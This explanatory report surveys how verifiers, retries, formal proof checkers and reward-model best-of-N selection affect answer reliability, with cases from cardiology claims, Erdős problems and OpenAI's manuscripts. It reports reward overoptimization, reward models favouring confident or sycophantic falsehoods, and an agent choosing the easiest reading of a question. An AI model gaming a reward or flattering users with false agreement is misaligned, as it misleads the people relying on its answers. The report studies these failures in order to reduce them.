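AUROC doesn't depend on how common unsupported claims are, but precision does. At a threshold of 0.5, the verifier flagged 1,035 of the 1,206 unsupported claims (86%) and 1,549 of the 5,715 supported ones (27%), so its precision was 40%. With equal numbers of supported and unsupported claims, the same rates would have given a precision of 76%.

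AUROC also can't show whether 0.5 is a sensible threshold, since halving every score would leave the AUROC unchanged. But a better threshold would help only a little, because 19% of supported claims scored below 0.10. The precision figures are approximate, since the researchers could not match every claim to the human annotations.

The false alarms led to unnecessary editing. Annotators had found nothing wrong with 176 of the answers that the system selected for repair, but the system edited 83.5% of these.

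### Deleting, replacing or rewriting

Mulakkayala and colleagues also compared deleting a flagged claim, replacing it with a sentence from the source, and rewriting it. The system rejected any replacement or rewrite that contained a number, date or name missing from the source, or that failed a second check. When it rejected a rewrite, it tried a replacement, and when it rejected a replacement, it deleted the claim. The last column shows the share of 916 answers that Llama 3.1 70B classified as containing unsupported content.

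| Repair | Claims kept | Answers judged faulty |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 91.4% |
| Delete | 62.0% | 65.3% |
| Replace with source text | 71.6% | 69.1% |
| Rewrite | 79.3% | 70.5% |

One answer included the claim that a woman was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison, but the source supported only the prison term. Deleting the claim removed both details, while rewriting it kept the supported one. Replacement sometimes failed badly. In a restaurant review, it swapped a claim about the ambiance for a sentence about the menu, and that sentence still counted as a kept claim.

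Two other judge models ranked the repairs in the same order, but the percentages are unreliable. When annotators had marked an answer as free of unsupported content, Llama gave the same verdict only 21.6% of the time. The study also did not measure whether readers found the repaired answers useful. In medicine, deleting a claim is safer than rewriting it only if the claim isn't something the doctor needs, such as a warning.

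### Requiring two verifiers to agree

Masimov and colleagues suggest making the cardiology system more reliable by combining two verifiers. They had GPT-5.4 judge all 606 refuted claims again, along with 300 supported ones, using the same prompt and passages. The two verifiers agreed on 74% of these claims.

Requiring two verifiers to agree can mean two opposite rules. In Anthropic's staged filter, the system rewrites a claim only if both verifiers refute it. In Anthropic's 2025 design, a claim passes only if both accept it, so one refutation triggers a rewrite.

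| Claims flagged when | Number flagged | True errors | Precision | Share of all errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First verifier refutes | 606 | 284 | 47% | 39% |
| Both refute | 383 | 234 | 61% | 32% |
| Either refutes | about 1,130 | about 430 | 38% | 58% |

The last row and last column are rough estimates that extend the internist's findings on 100 accepted claims to all 14,274. Because the internist found only five errors, the first verifier's true share could range from about 23% to 75%.

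Requiring both to refute would miss 50 of the 284 hallucination instances (18%), but it would remove 173 of the 322 other flags and prevent nearly half of the cases in which rewriting did harm.

The paper predicts that combining the verifiers would catch four of the five errors that the internist found among accepted claims. This is possible only if one verifier's objection is enough to reject a claim, because the first verifier had accepted all five. GPT-5.4 labeled three refuted and a fourth unverifiable, so the prediction also counts "unverifiable" as an objection. This rule would also flag every sound claim for which GPT-5.4 found the passages inconclusive.

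Even three out of five overstates the share of missed errors that GPT-5.4's refutations would catch, because the internist reviewed all 11 of the accepted claims that GPT-5.4 refuted but only 89 of the 289 it did not refute. Each error found in the second group therefore represents about three, and adjusting for this lowers the share to about a third.

The better rule depends on what happens to a flagged claim. Automatic rewriting can damage a sound claim, so both verifiers should have to refute it first. Sending a claim to a doctor takes only time, so one refutation should be enough. Three of the 11 accepted claims that GPT-5.4 refuted were wrong, compared with about 2% of the other accepted claims.

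### Verifiers that make the same mistakes

Agreement between verifiers is most informative when they make different mistakes, but these two often made the same ones. GPT-5.4 refuted 48% of the sound claims that the first verifier had wrongly refuted, but only about 3% of the sound claims that the first had accepted. This is probably partly because both used the same five passages. The human review may also have mislabeled as sound some claims that both verifiers were right to refute, and Masimov and colleagues plan to re-examine these cases.

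Using a model from another developer may not solve this. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) tested a second stage that could replace a first model's verdict on 300 real-world claims. It improved overall accuracy in every version but overturned four or five of every 100 correct verdicts. Switching the model that audited the evidence from Qwen to Gemma did not make the second stage's errors more independent of the first's. When each model judged claims alone, the errors of the larger Qwen model and Gemma overlapped more (0.78) than those of two Qwen models of different sizes (0.52), on a scale where 0 is the overlap expected from their accuracy alone and 1 is complete overlap.

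Adding more verifiers has the same limitation. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, which is close to checking a claim against a passage. If *k* judges have an average correlation *φ* between their errors, they carry about as much information as

$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\varphi}$$

independent judges. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, this is only 2.2. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, while independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have been wrong together.

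*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors overlap more between models from the same developer and between more accurate models. Choosing a verifier from another family is still reasonable, as the results of Tan and colleagues suggested, but a developer should measure how much the verifier's errors overlap with the first model's.

A verifier that uses a different source of information may help more. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested tools that detect invented references in scientific papers. On its own, GPT-5.1 caught 84% of faulty references but also flagged 41% of valid ones. Letting it search publication databases raised these figures to 97% and 48%, because models with this access tended to flag a reference as soon as one search found no match. When a rule-based program checked the references first and passed only the uncertain ones to GPT-5.1,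 the combination caught 97% of faulty references and flagged only 4% of valid ones.

Those results are probably too favorable, because the researchers developed the program alongside the test. If only one reference in 100 were faulty, about four out of five flags would be false alarms, even with the same error rates.

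## Seven hundred Erdős problems: filtering when correct answers are rare

Most claims in the cardiology answers were true before anyone checked them, but nearly all of a model's attempts at unsolved mathematics are wrong. As a result, a filter that works well on easier material can let through mostly errors. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) give detailed figures on this problem in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*. They ran Aletheia, a Google DeepMind research agent, on 700 problems left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, all of which a public database listed as open.

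### How Aletheia checks its own work

*Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes Aletheia, an agent that runs a Gemini model in three roles. A generator writes a proof in ordinary English, a verifier looks for flaws, and a reviser rewrites the proof. The cycle repeats until the verifier approves a version or the agent reaches a preset limit and returns no answer.

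The team found that the model could recognize flaws it had missed while writing a proof when it checked the proof in a separate step, without the long working behind it. They suggest that training may reward bluffing, or that the working makes a wrong conclusion look better supported than it is.

The method did well on problems with known solutions. Aletheia answered 29 of 30 Olympiad-style problems and scored 96% on those it answered. On a set of doctoral-level exercises, it answered fewer than 60%, and more than 82% of those answers were right.

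### From 700 problems to 13

Aletheia worked through the Erdős problems in one week in December 2025 and returned 212 answers that its verifier had approved. A group of mathematicians, most of them not specialists in the relevant topics, narrowed these to 27 candidates, which specialists then examined closely. The table gives the final verdicts on all 212.

| Verdict | Answers |
|---|---|
| Flawed proof | 137 |
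| Correct proof, but not of the question Erdős intended | 50 |
| Correct answer to the intended question | 13 |
| Too ambiguous to grade | 12 |

Of the 200 answers that the mathematicians could grade, 31.5% were technically correct, but only 6.5% answered the intended question.

The team did not have time to grade Aletheia's work on the other 488 problems, so nobody knows how many sound proofs the verifier rejected. Aletheia returned correct proofs for 63 problems, which leaves at most 637 for which it had none. The verifier accepted flawed proofs for 137 of these, or more than one in five. The revision cycle may explain much of this, because every rewrite gives a wrong proof another chance to pass.

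Some of the 13 successes also contained errors. For Problem 652, Aletheia cited a theorem from a 1992 paper that the mathematicians could not find. A 1998 paper by the same two researchers contains a similar theorem with different exponents. The argument still worked once the team corrected the exponents.

Problem 654 asks whether, among *n* points in the plane with no four on a circle, at least one point must have almost *n* different distances to the others. Aletheia showed that the answer is no by placing the points on two perpendicular lines, in pairs at equal distances on either side of the crossing. Any point on one line is equally far from both members of a pair on the other line. Half of its distances to the other line are repeats, so every point has fewer than ¾*n* different distances. The same output gave a wrong answer to a harder version of the problem, in which no three points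 may lie on a line. If the verifier had checked each claim separately, as the cardiology system does, it could have accepted the first answer and rejected the second.

### Correct proofs of the wrong question

Of the 63 correct proofs, 50 (79%) answered a question Erdős had not meant to ask, often a trivial one. This usually happened because a technical term had more than one valid meaning and the team had not given Aletheia the definitions on the database's website. Sometimes the listed question was itself wrong. For example, Aletheia correctly answered Problem 75, about infinite graphs, as the website stated it, but outside experts then pointed out that this was not the intended problem. Erdős had misstated the question in a 1995 paper, and the website had copied it accurately.

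Feng and colleagues also report that Aletheia tends to choose whichever reading of an ambiguous question is easiest to answer, even when a specialist would see that it can't be the intended one. The filter strengthens this tendency because most attempts at the intended question fail, and the verifier has a good chance of rejecting them. Attempts at a trivial version usually succeed, so they should pass as proofs. Even a perfect judge of proofs would have accepted all 63, including the 50 that answered the wrong question. Removing those 50 requires a separate check of whether each proof answers the question the user asked.

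### Four new solutions or five

Some accounts of the study list five new solutions from Aletheia and eight that were already in the literature, while others list four and nine. The counts differ because of Problem 935. After the paper first appeared, the mathematician Wouter van Doorn noticed that he had posted the same construction in November 2025, in a comment on a nearly identical problem, so the version of 5 February 2026 gives the counts as four and nine.

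In five of the nine, Aletheia identified a published solution. In the other four it wrote its own proof, and people later found an earlier proof. One of these four problems was almost the same as a question from China's 2012 Olympiad team selection test, and a remark in a 1981 paper had settled another.

The count of new solutions fell from nine to four entirely because of the search for earlier work, not because of errors in the proofs. This search was the most laborious part of the project. Feng and colleagues warn that a model may reproduce a result from its training text without crediting anyone, and that checking the proof cannot reveal this. They could rule it out for van Doorn's comment because he posted it after the model's training data cutoff. They think none of the four remaining solutions would merit a research paper by itself.

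### The effect of rarity

Aletheia correctly answered the intended question for 13 of 700 problems, or about 2%. Suppose 2% of attempts are right, and a verifier accepts 90% of the right ones and 5% of the wrong ones. About 73% of the answers it accepts would then be wrong, by the formula given earlier for the false share of accepted candidates. If 60% of attempts were right, only 3.6% of the answers the same verifier accepts would be wrong.

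This is why Aletheia's results on exercises were a poor guide to its reliability on open problems. The comparison is inexact because the Erdős study used an earlier, substantially weaker Gemini model than the tests on exercises. The weaker model would have further lowered the share of correct attempts and probably made the verifier worse too.

When 2% of attempts are right and the verifier accepts 90% of those, it would have to accept only about one in 500 wrong attempts to bring the wrong share of accepted answers down to 10%. A second check with the same error rates would reduce the wrong share from 73% to 13%, but only if the two checks' mistakes were independent, unlike those of the two cardiology verifiers.

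The filter was still useful because it reduced the number of proofs that people had to read by 70%, and experts' time was the project's scarcest resource. But experts still had to check the 212 remaining answers, because a system that sent them straight to users would have been wrong most of the time.

### Trying until something passes

A developer whose model rarely succeeds will naturally let it try again. Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, analyze what this does to the answers that pass. Let *α* be the chance that an attempt is right and *ε* the chance that the verifier accepts a wrong one. If the verifier accepts every right attempt, the share of accepted attempts that are wrong is

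$$\frac{(1-\alpha)\varepsilon}{\alpha+(1-\alpha)\varepsilon}.$$

This formula does not depend on the number of attempts, so for a single problem with a known *α*, an answer accepted on the tenth try is as likely to be correct as one accepted on the first. In practice nobody knows *α*, and nine failures are evidence that it is low. Rao and colleagues prove that for problems on which about one attempt in *N* passes, the expected share of false passes rises with *N*. They call this false-positive amplification.

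They tested the prediction by having human experts check solutions that a verifier had accepted. The experts judged 28% of them wrong when the problem had needed two attempts, 35% when it had needed three or four, and 49% when it had needed five to eight. Such solutions often have a correct final answer but incorrect reasoning. Two language models that judged the same kind of solutions marked far fewer as wrong, 24% and 13% in the group that needed the most attempts. A developer who audited the verifier with either model would have badly underestimated how often it accepted wrong solutions.

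In a hypothetical set of 1,000 problems, the model is right 20% of the time on half of them and never right on the other half. The verifier again accepts 90% of right attempts and 5% of wrong ones, and its mistakes are independent. The system returns the first answer that passes.

| Attempts allowed | Right answers | Wrong answers | No answer | Wrong share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 45 | 865 | 33% |
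| 10 | 375 | 284 | 341 | 43% |
| 40 | 409 | 527 | 64 | 56% |

The first few retries help a great deal, but going from 10 attempts to 40 adds 34 right answers and 243 wrong ones. By the tenth attempt, the system has solved most of the problems it can solve, and further attempts mainly give the verifier more chances to accept a wrong answer to the others. A limit on attempts, like Aletheia's, protects accuracy and saves computation.

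Rao and colleagues studied how to collect training examples, where false passes do lasting damage because the model learns from them. Sampling 16 solutions per problem instead of two produced three times as many training pairs for Llama 3.1 8B, but the trained model's average score on mathematics tests was slightly lower, at 20.7 instead of 21.7. They attribute this to lucky guesses, though they also argue that learning from solutions the model rarely produces makes training less stable.

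### First Proof: two runs, different answers

In February 2026, a group of mathematicians released First Proof, a set of ten problems from their own research that they had solved but not yet published. Google DeepMind ran Aletheia on the set twice, with a different Gemini model each time. Both runs answered the same six problems and returned nothing for the other four. For each of the six, most of the experts consulted judged at least one answer correct, although the vote on Problem 8 was five to two.

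The score of six out of ten counts the better of the two runs' answers to each problem, and experts had to judge which was better. Individually, one run answered four of the six problems correctly and the other answered five. On Problems 5, 7 and 8, one run gave a correct answer and the other a wrong one, and Aletheia's verifier had approved both. Without an expert, someone choosing at random between the two answers to each problem would have got 4.5 right on average.

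OpenAI tried the same problems with an unreleased model and published attempts at all ten. *Our First Proof submissions* (OpenAI, 2026) says that at least five of the attempts have a high chance of being correct. OpenAI had also believed its proof for Problem 2 was correct, until the official commentary and analysis by other mathematicians convinced it otherwise. Its process relied more on people than Google's did. Staff sometimes suggested strategies that had looked promising in earlier attempts, and for some problems they chose the best of several proofs themselves.

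Aletheia alone solved Problems 2, 7 and 8, and OpenAI's model alone solved 4 and 6. Together they solved eight of the ten. Pooling candidates from both developers would have raised coverage, but whoever pooled them would have had to reject OpenAI's convincing but wrong proof of Problem 2.

### Formal proof checkers

A formal proof checker such as Lean avoids much of this difficulty. A mathematician or model writes both the theorem and its proof in a precise computer language, and a small program checks every step. The program practically never accepts an invalid proof, so *ε* is close to zero. The share of accepted proofs that are wrong therefore stays near zero, no matter how rare correct proofs are or how many attempts the model makes.

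Lean also removes disagreements about rigor. Five mathematicians graded Aletheia's original proof for Problem 1051, which asks whether certain infinite sums are always irrational. Four accepted it, but the fifth rejected it because an important step relied on unspecified "standard comparison theorems", and the graders could not resolve the disagreement by discussion. The paper instead presents a proof from another run, and a team member has since formalized that proof in Lean.

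But the checker only establishes that the proof proves the formal statement. Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) stress in *From Solvers to Research* that someone must still determine whether this statement captures the intended problem and whether the result is new. When correct proofs are rare, even a few mistranslated problems can account for most of the proofs that pass. Suppose a developer translates 100 open problems into Lean and accidentally makes five of them trivial. If the model proves all five, and also proves 2% of the 95 faithful translations, then more than 70% of its checked proofs will be of the wrong statement. The 50 misread Erdős problems make this a realistic worry.

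Checking the statement is easiest when it is short and mathematicians agree on what it means. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis announced in November 2026 runs to about 17 million lines of Lean, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026). Nobody has to read them all to trust the result, because the hypothesis takes only a few lines to state. By contrast, when OpenAI released a Lean proof in September about the equations of fluid flow, critics disputed whether its formal statement matched the informal one.

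Feng and colleagues point out that only a tiny part of the mathematical literature exists in Lean, so a model that must work in Lean has fewer known results to build on. For its collection of open problems, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* instead selects problems whose solutions a program can verify, because Epoch AI does not consider AI grading of advanced proofs in ordinary language reliable enough.

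### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented solutions to ten long-standing problems, all with Lean proofs. Willison (2026) noted that the company had not disclosed how many other problems it had tried without success. That number affects how often readers should expect the model to succeed. It also affects how much they should trust a proof written in ordinary language, but not one that Lean has checked.

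In October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts covering 372 families of results and said its model had attempted about 4,000 problems. Liu notes that about half of the manuscripts were unverified at release, so readers had to judge those arguments themselves.

Within days, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts over a sign error and revised another fourteen. A single error affecting three papers suggests that they shared a step, so errors in such a collection are probably not independent. These 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the total, but they are only the ones in which somebody found a problem quickly. If a verifier accepted a false proof for even 1% of the about 3,600 problems that the model failed to solve, it would add about 36 false results, equal to a tenth of the 372 families.

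Some evidence suggests that more mistakes remain. Liu reports that OSVerify, a checking agent he presents as one of his group's own systems, found mistakes in 11 of these preprints that OpenAI's own model had overlooked. This does not mean that the 11 results are false, because a mistake can be anything from a slip in the notation to a fatal gap.

OSVerify uses two agents. One proposes specific errors in a proof, and the other checks whether each is real, which should reduce false alarms. In another test, three leading AI systems reviewed a number theory paper for 12 rounds without finding an error. OSVerify, running on a model older than one of the three, found an error and suggested a fix.

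## Reward models and best-of-N: what happens as candidates multiply

Mathematicians can settle whether a proof is correct, but most answers to everyday requests are only better or worse than one another. Developers usually rank such answers with a reward model, a language model adapted to output a single number for each answer. GopherCite's ranker was one. Training adjusts the scores to fit people's choices between pairs of answers. Under the usual assumption, called the Bradley–Terry model, people choose answer A over answer B with probability

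$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}},$$

where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the two scores. Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of 1 means about 73%. The scores therefore predict what people will choose, which is not always what is true.

Best-of-N returns whichever of N candidates has the highest score. A larger set is more likely to contain a good answer, but also a bad one with a mistakenly high score, so beyond some point adding candidates can make the returned answer worse. Similarly, repeated attempts at a hard problem give a verifier more chances to accept a false proof.

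### Why the top score misleads

A candidate's score is its true quality plus some error, and the highest scorer in a large set usually owes its place to both. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out the simplest case, in which quality and error are independent and normally distributed. If a candidate scores *s* above average, its expected quality above average is

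$$s\cdot\frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_e^2},$$

where $\sigma_q$ and $\sigma_e$ are the standard deviations of quality and error. If both are 1, only half of the lead is real. The best of 16 candidates then has an average score of 2.5 and an average quality of 1.25, while the best of 1,000 has 4.6 and 2.3. The overestimate grows with N, but so does the quality, so this kind of error alone never makes extra candidates harmful.

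For that to happen, the reward model has to be worse at judging unusual answers. Gao and colleagues give the example of length. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may give a high score to an extremely long answer that is no better than a shorter one. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 has a fault that earns it a higher score than any candidate without the fault. Best-of-N will then pick a faulty candidate whenever the set contains one, which happens 1.6% of the time with 16 candidates and 63% of the time with 1,000.

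### The OpenAI experiment of 2022

Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, wanted to measure this effect, but human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judgment. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels. A language model with 1.2 billion parameters then generated the candidates, a proxy picked one, and the gold model scored the pick.

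As N grew, the average gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. The gold scores fit the curve

$$R = d(a-bd),$$

where *R* is the gain over a single answer, and *a* and *b* are constants that depend on the proxy. The distance *d* is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model, which measures how far selection has shifted the probabilities of different answers. The usual expression for this divergence is

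$$\ln N-\frac{N-1}{N}.$$

At N = 16 it is about 1.84, so *d* is about 1.35.

The curve peaks at *d* = *a*/(2*b*) and returns to zero at twice that distance. The table illustrates this for a hypothetical proxy whose peak is at 16 candidates.

| Candidates | Divergence | *d* | Gain, as a share of the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 83% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 100% |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 84% |
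| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 37% |
| 4,200 | 7.34 | 2.71 | 0% |

The decline is slow because the divergence grows only with the logarithm of N. A developer who samples six times as many candidates as the peak requires loses about a sixth of the gain and wastes a lot of computation.

Gao and colleagues chose the formula using results up to N = 1,000, and it then successfully predicted results up to N = 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller *b*, so the gold score declined later and more gently. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. A larger generator gained less from selection because its answers were better to begin with, and its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence as a smaller generator's.

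The expression for the divergence is an upper bound, although many papers had treated it as exact. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model with two equally likely answers, one good and one bad. Best-of-16 returns the good one almost every time, which nearly doubles its probability. The true divergence is therefore about 0.69, while the expression gives 1.84. The true value never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69, however large N becomes. The expression is nearly exact when the model is unlikely to produce the same answer twice among its N samples, as with long free text. Short factual answers repeat often, and more samples don't change the result once the highest-scoring answer has appeared.

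One of the questions in the experiment was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 candidates, a small proxy chose "A sponge". With 100, it chose a sentence about a tornado full of sharp debris, which had a higher proxy score than the sponge (0.90 against 0.23) but a lower gold score (−0.34 against 0.48). With 30,000, it chose a description of a pothole, which the gold model scored above the sponge. Gao and colleagues caution that single questions do not follow the average curve closely. The pothole also illustrates a limit of the design, because the gold model is itself a reward model that makes errors, and the experiment treats its scores as correct.

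More recent experiments use the same setup with larger models. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a gold model with 70 billion parameters to label data for proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. Their formula also accounts for how much preference data the proxy learned from, and it explains 97% to 99% of the variation in their results. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), cites an analysis showing that a rise followed by a decline is inevitable for a broad class of methods like best-of-N. The analysis does not establish how many candidates it takes for the decline to start. Meena's replies made less sense with 400 candidates than with 20, while GopherCite was still doing well with 64.

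### Search that discarded every valid path

Best-of-N scores only finished answers. A system can instead score partial answers and drop the weak ones, so it doesn't finish solutions that went wrong early. Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, tested this with Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B. They used problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and MATH, a set of competition problems graded from Level 1 to Level 5.

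Their program worked on several partial solutions at once. At each step the model wrote eight continuations of every partial solution, a verifier scored them, and the program kept the highest-scoring eighth. One type of verifier estimated the chance that a partial solution would lead to the right answer, and the other judged whether the latest step was correct. For comparison, the researchers had the same models write complete solutions independently, with no verifier, and measured coverage for both methods.

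With a single finished solution, search was well ahead of plain repeated sampling. On GSM8K, search with the step verifier raised coverage by more than 20 percentage points. Once there were 16 solutions, repeated sampling had overtaken it, and at 32 repeated sampling led by about 5 points. On MATH, repeated sampling overtook search with the other verifier at 4 solutions and led by about 20 points at 32. The table shows search's lead or deficit on MATH with DeepSeekMath, in percentage points of coverage.

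| Problems | Outcome verifier, 1 solution | Outcome verifier, 32 solutions | Step verifier, 1 solution | Step verifier, 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 5 | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 5, with none in training | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

Search had an advantage in this comparison because it generated roughly eight times as much text for each finished solution. It still fell furthest behind on hard problems, where early pruning was expected to help most.

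To find the cause, Yu, Li and Wang had the model complete each partial solution from the failed searches several times. They counted a partial solution as valid if any completion reached the right answer. In 77% to 89% of the failures with the outcome verifier, the program discarded every valid partial solution it had at some step. This risk grows with the length of the solution. If a verifier keeps at least one valid path 95% of the time at each step, a valid path remains after ten steps only about 60% of the time. Independent samples avoid this risk because no early decision can eliminate all of them.

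These results concern coverage, so someone who wants one answer still has to choose among the 32 independent solutions, and an unreliable verifier may choose badly there too. Repeated sampling gives its full advantage only when a reliable checker, such as a proof checker or a good set of software tests, can select the final answer.

### Stopping at a smaller N

The simplest response to over-optimization is to generate fewer candidates. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove a bound on how far the returned answer falls short of a good one. For quality measured from 0 to 1, and leaving out constant and logarithmic factors, the shortfall is at most about

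$$\frac{C}{N}+\varepsilon\sqrt{N}.$$

Here *ε* is the reward model's typical error on the generator's ordinary answers, and *C* measures how rare good answers are. If one answer in ten is correct, *C* is 10. As N grows, the first term shrinks because the set is more likely to contain a good candidate, but the second grows because the set is also more likely to contain an overrated one.

The best N is roughly proportional to (*C*/*ε*)^(2/3), so halving the reward model's error justifies about 1.6 times as many candidates. Harder requests have a larger *C*, so they also justify more candidates. This estimate comes from a worst-case bound, but Huang and colleagues construct cases in which the loss does grow with the square root of N.

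A developer rarely knows *C* or *ε*, and both vary between requests, so any single N will be too small for some requests and too large for others. Testing several values of N on requests with known answers gives a setting that works reasonably well on average, but it may not hold for a different reward model or a new kind of request.

### Choosing at random among high scorers

Another response is to rely less on the exact order of the scores. Yu, Li and Wang replaced the strict ranking in their search with a random draw, in which a candidate with score *s* is chosen with probability proportional to $e^{s/T}$, where *T* is a temperature like the one used in text generation. With scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2, a temperature of 0.1 gives the candidates chances of about 73%, 27% and less than 0.1%. At a temperature of 10, each has about a one in three chance.

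At every temperature tested, the random draw kept a valid path more often than strict ranking did. The gain was at most 2 points on GSM8K, but 5 to 12 points on MATH problems from a difficulty level missing from the training data. On those problems, even a temperature of 10, which nearly ignores the verifier, gained about 11 points. If strict ranking does worse than an almost random draw, the verifier is giving its highest scores to paths that share the same mistake. However, the program kept eight paths at a time and needed only one of them to be valid, so a random draw is much less attractive when the system must return a single answer.

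Huang and colleagues propose a method called inference-time pessimism for that case. It gives each candidate whose score *s* is above a cut-off *λ* a weight of (*s* − *λ*)/*β*, where the developer chooses *β*, and gives the others no weight. The program sets *λ* so that the average weight is 1, then draws a candidate roughly in proportion to the weights.

Suppose five candidates have scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3. With *β* = 0.2, the cut-off is about 0.43, and the top three have chances of 47%, 37% and 17% of being chosen. With *β* = 0.02, the cut-off rises to 0.8 and only the top candidate remains, as in ordinary best-of-N.

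The advantage is that the weights are capped. Best-of-N can make a rare answer up to N times as likely as it was in the original model. For scores between 0 and 1 and *β* = 0.1, the pessimistic method can make it only about 10 times as likely, however many candidates the model generates. The overrated answer that appears once in 1,000 samples would reach the user at most about 1% of the time, instead of 63%. The cap also limits how often a rare answer that is truly excellent reaches the user.

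In tests with the small model Phi-3-Mini and up to 8,192 candidates, the benefit depended on the reward model. With the smallest, at 1.4 billion parameters, best-of-N lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 5.6% relative to a single answer, while the pessimistic method raised it by 0.9%. With a reward model of 7 billion parameters, best-of-N raised accuracy by 13.1% and the pessimistic method by 12.4%, a difference within the margin of error. Many of the other differences were not significant either, even though Huang and colleagues reported results for the pessimistic method at its best *β*. A developer with a weak reward model would have gained far more by replacing it than by changing the selection rule.

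### Penalizing uncertain scores

The pessimistic method limits every rare answer, even when the reward model has scored it correctly. Yu, Wu and Block consider this too conservative. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), they instead subtract a penalty from each candidate's score based on that score's uncertainty.

The uncertainty estimate comes from a small network that is trained to predict the reward model's internal activations on typical answers. It predicts poorly on answers unlike those in its training data, so its error indicates how unusual an answer is for the reward model. The ranker subtracts a multiple of this error from the reward model's score and ranks answers by the result. The table gives the percentage of correct answers from Llama 3.2 3B on GSM8K and on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of varied reasoning tasks. The small network was trained only on answers to GSM8K problems.

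| Ranked by | GSM8K, best N | GSM8K, N = 512 | BIG-Bench Hard, best N | BIG-Bench Hard, N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3 | 71.5 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| Reward model minus penalty | 82.6 | 81.1 | 18.5 | 11.0 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3 | 80.3 | 22.9 | 22.1 |

The penalty prevented most of the decline on GSM8K. On BIG-Bench Hard, ignoring the reward model and returning the most typical answer worked best, so using the reward model made results worse there. That model was small and dated from 2023, and a better one would presumably need less correction from the penalty.

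Like semantic entropy, the penalty does little about errors that the model repeats in nearly every sample. It can even make them more likely to be selected, because a rare correct answer may receive a large penalty.

Some reward models estimate the uncertainty of their scores. *RewardUQ* (2026) describes a framework for building and testing reward models that output an upper and a lower bound with each score. A cautious ranker would choose the candidate with the highest lower bound. If one candidate scores 0.84 with a margin of 0.10 and another scores 0.82 with a margin of 0.02, their lower bounds are 0.74 and 0.80, so the ranker picks the second. The ranking is only as reliable as the margins. This method also settles a near-tie by picking the candidate with the less uncertain score, whereas a direct comparison would examine how the two answers differ.

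### Confident and agreeable falsehoods

None of these methods corrects a reward model that consistently gives false answers high scores. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five open reward models on questions with known answers, adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" to some candidate answers. A good reward model would rank a direct correct answer first, then a hedged correct one, then a hedged wrong one, and a direct wrong one last. All five tended to score direct wrong answers above hedged wrong ones. When the correct answer was hedged, their accuracy at choosing it over a wrong answer fell by an average of 22.6%.

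Best-of-N can greatly magnify this bias. Suppose a model that does not know someone's birthday answers "I don't know" 80% of the time and invents a date the other 20%. If the reward model scored any date above "I don't know", best-of-16 would return an invented date whenever at least one sample contained one, which happens 97% of the time. This is an extreme case, since Fein and colleagues tested hedged answers, not refusals, but it shows how selection can undo a generator's training to abstain.

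Reward models learn the bias against hedging from the people who rate answers. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) summarizes studies in which raters also noticed fewer factual errors in assertive text. A larger reward model trained on these raters' choices might therefore do no better.

Fein and colleagues also tested whether reward models favor answers that agree with the user. For each reward model, they took the questions on which it had scored the right option highest and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The reward models then favored the user's wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases. The model at the top of a public leaderboard did so in 31%.

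Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, tested how often best-of-N selects such answers as N grows. Their prompts were factual questions in which the user stated a false belief, for example by suggesting a wrong answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on 30% to 40% of the prompts. On those prompts, best-of-N returned answers that endorsed the falsehood more often as N increased, while on the rest it did so less often.

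Preference-trained scores therefore favor agreeable falsehoods on a large minority of such questions, and adding candidates amplifies the scores' existing bias in either direction. The average score gap does not always predict that direction, because at large N the result depends on which kind of answer is more common among the very highest scores. A few extreme scores can outweigh a better average. Best-of-N also needs varied candidates, so it has little effect when the generator almost always corrects the user. Fein and colleagues tested reward models with at most 8 billion parameters, and the leading developers' private models may behave differently.

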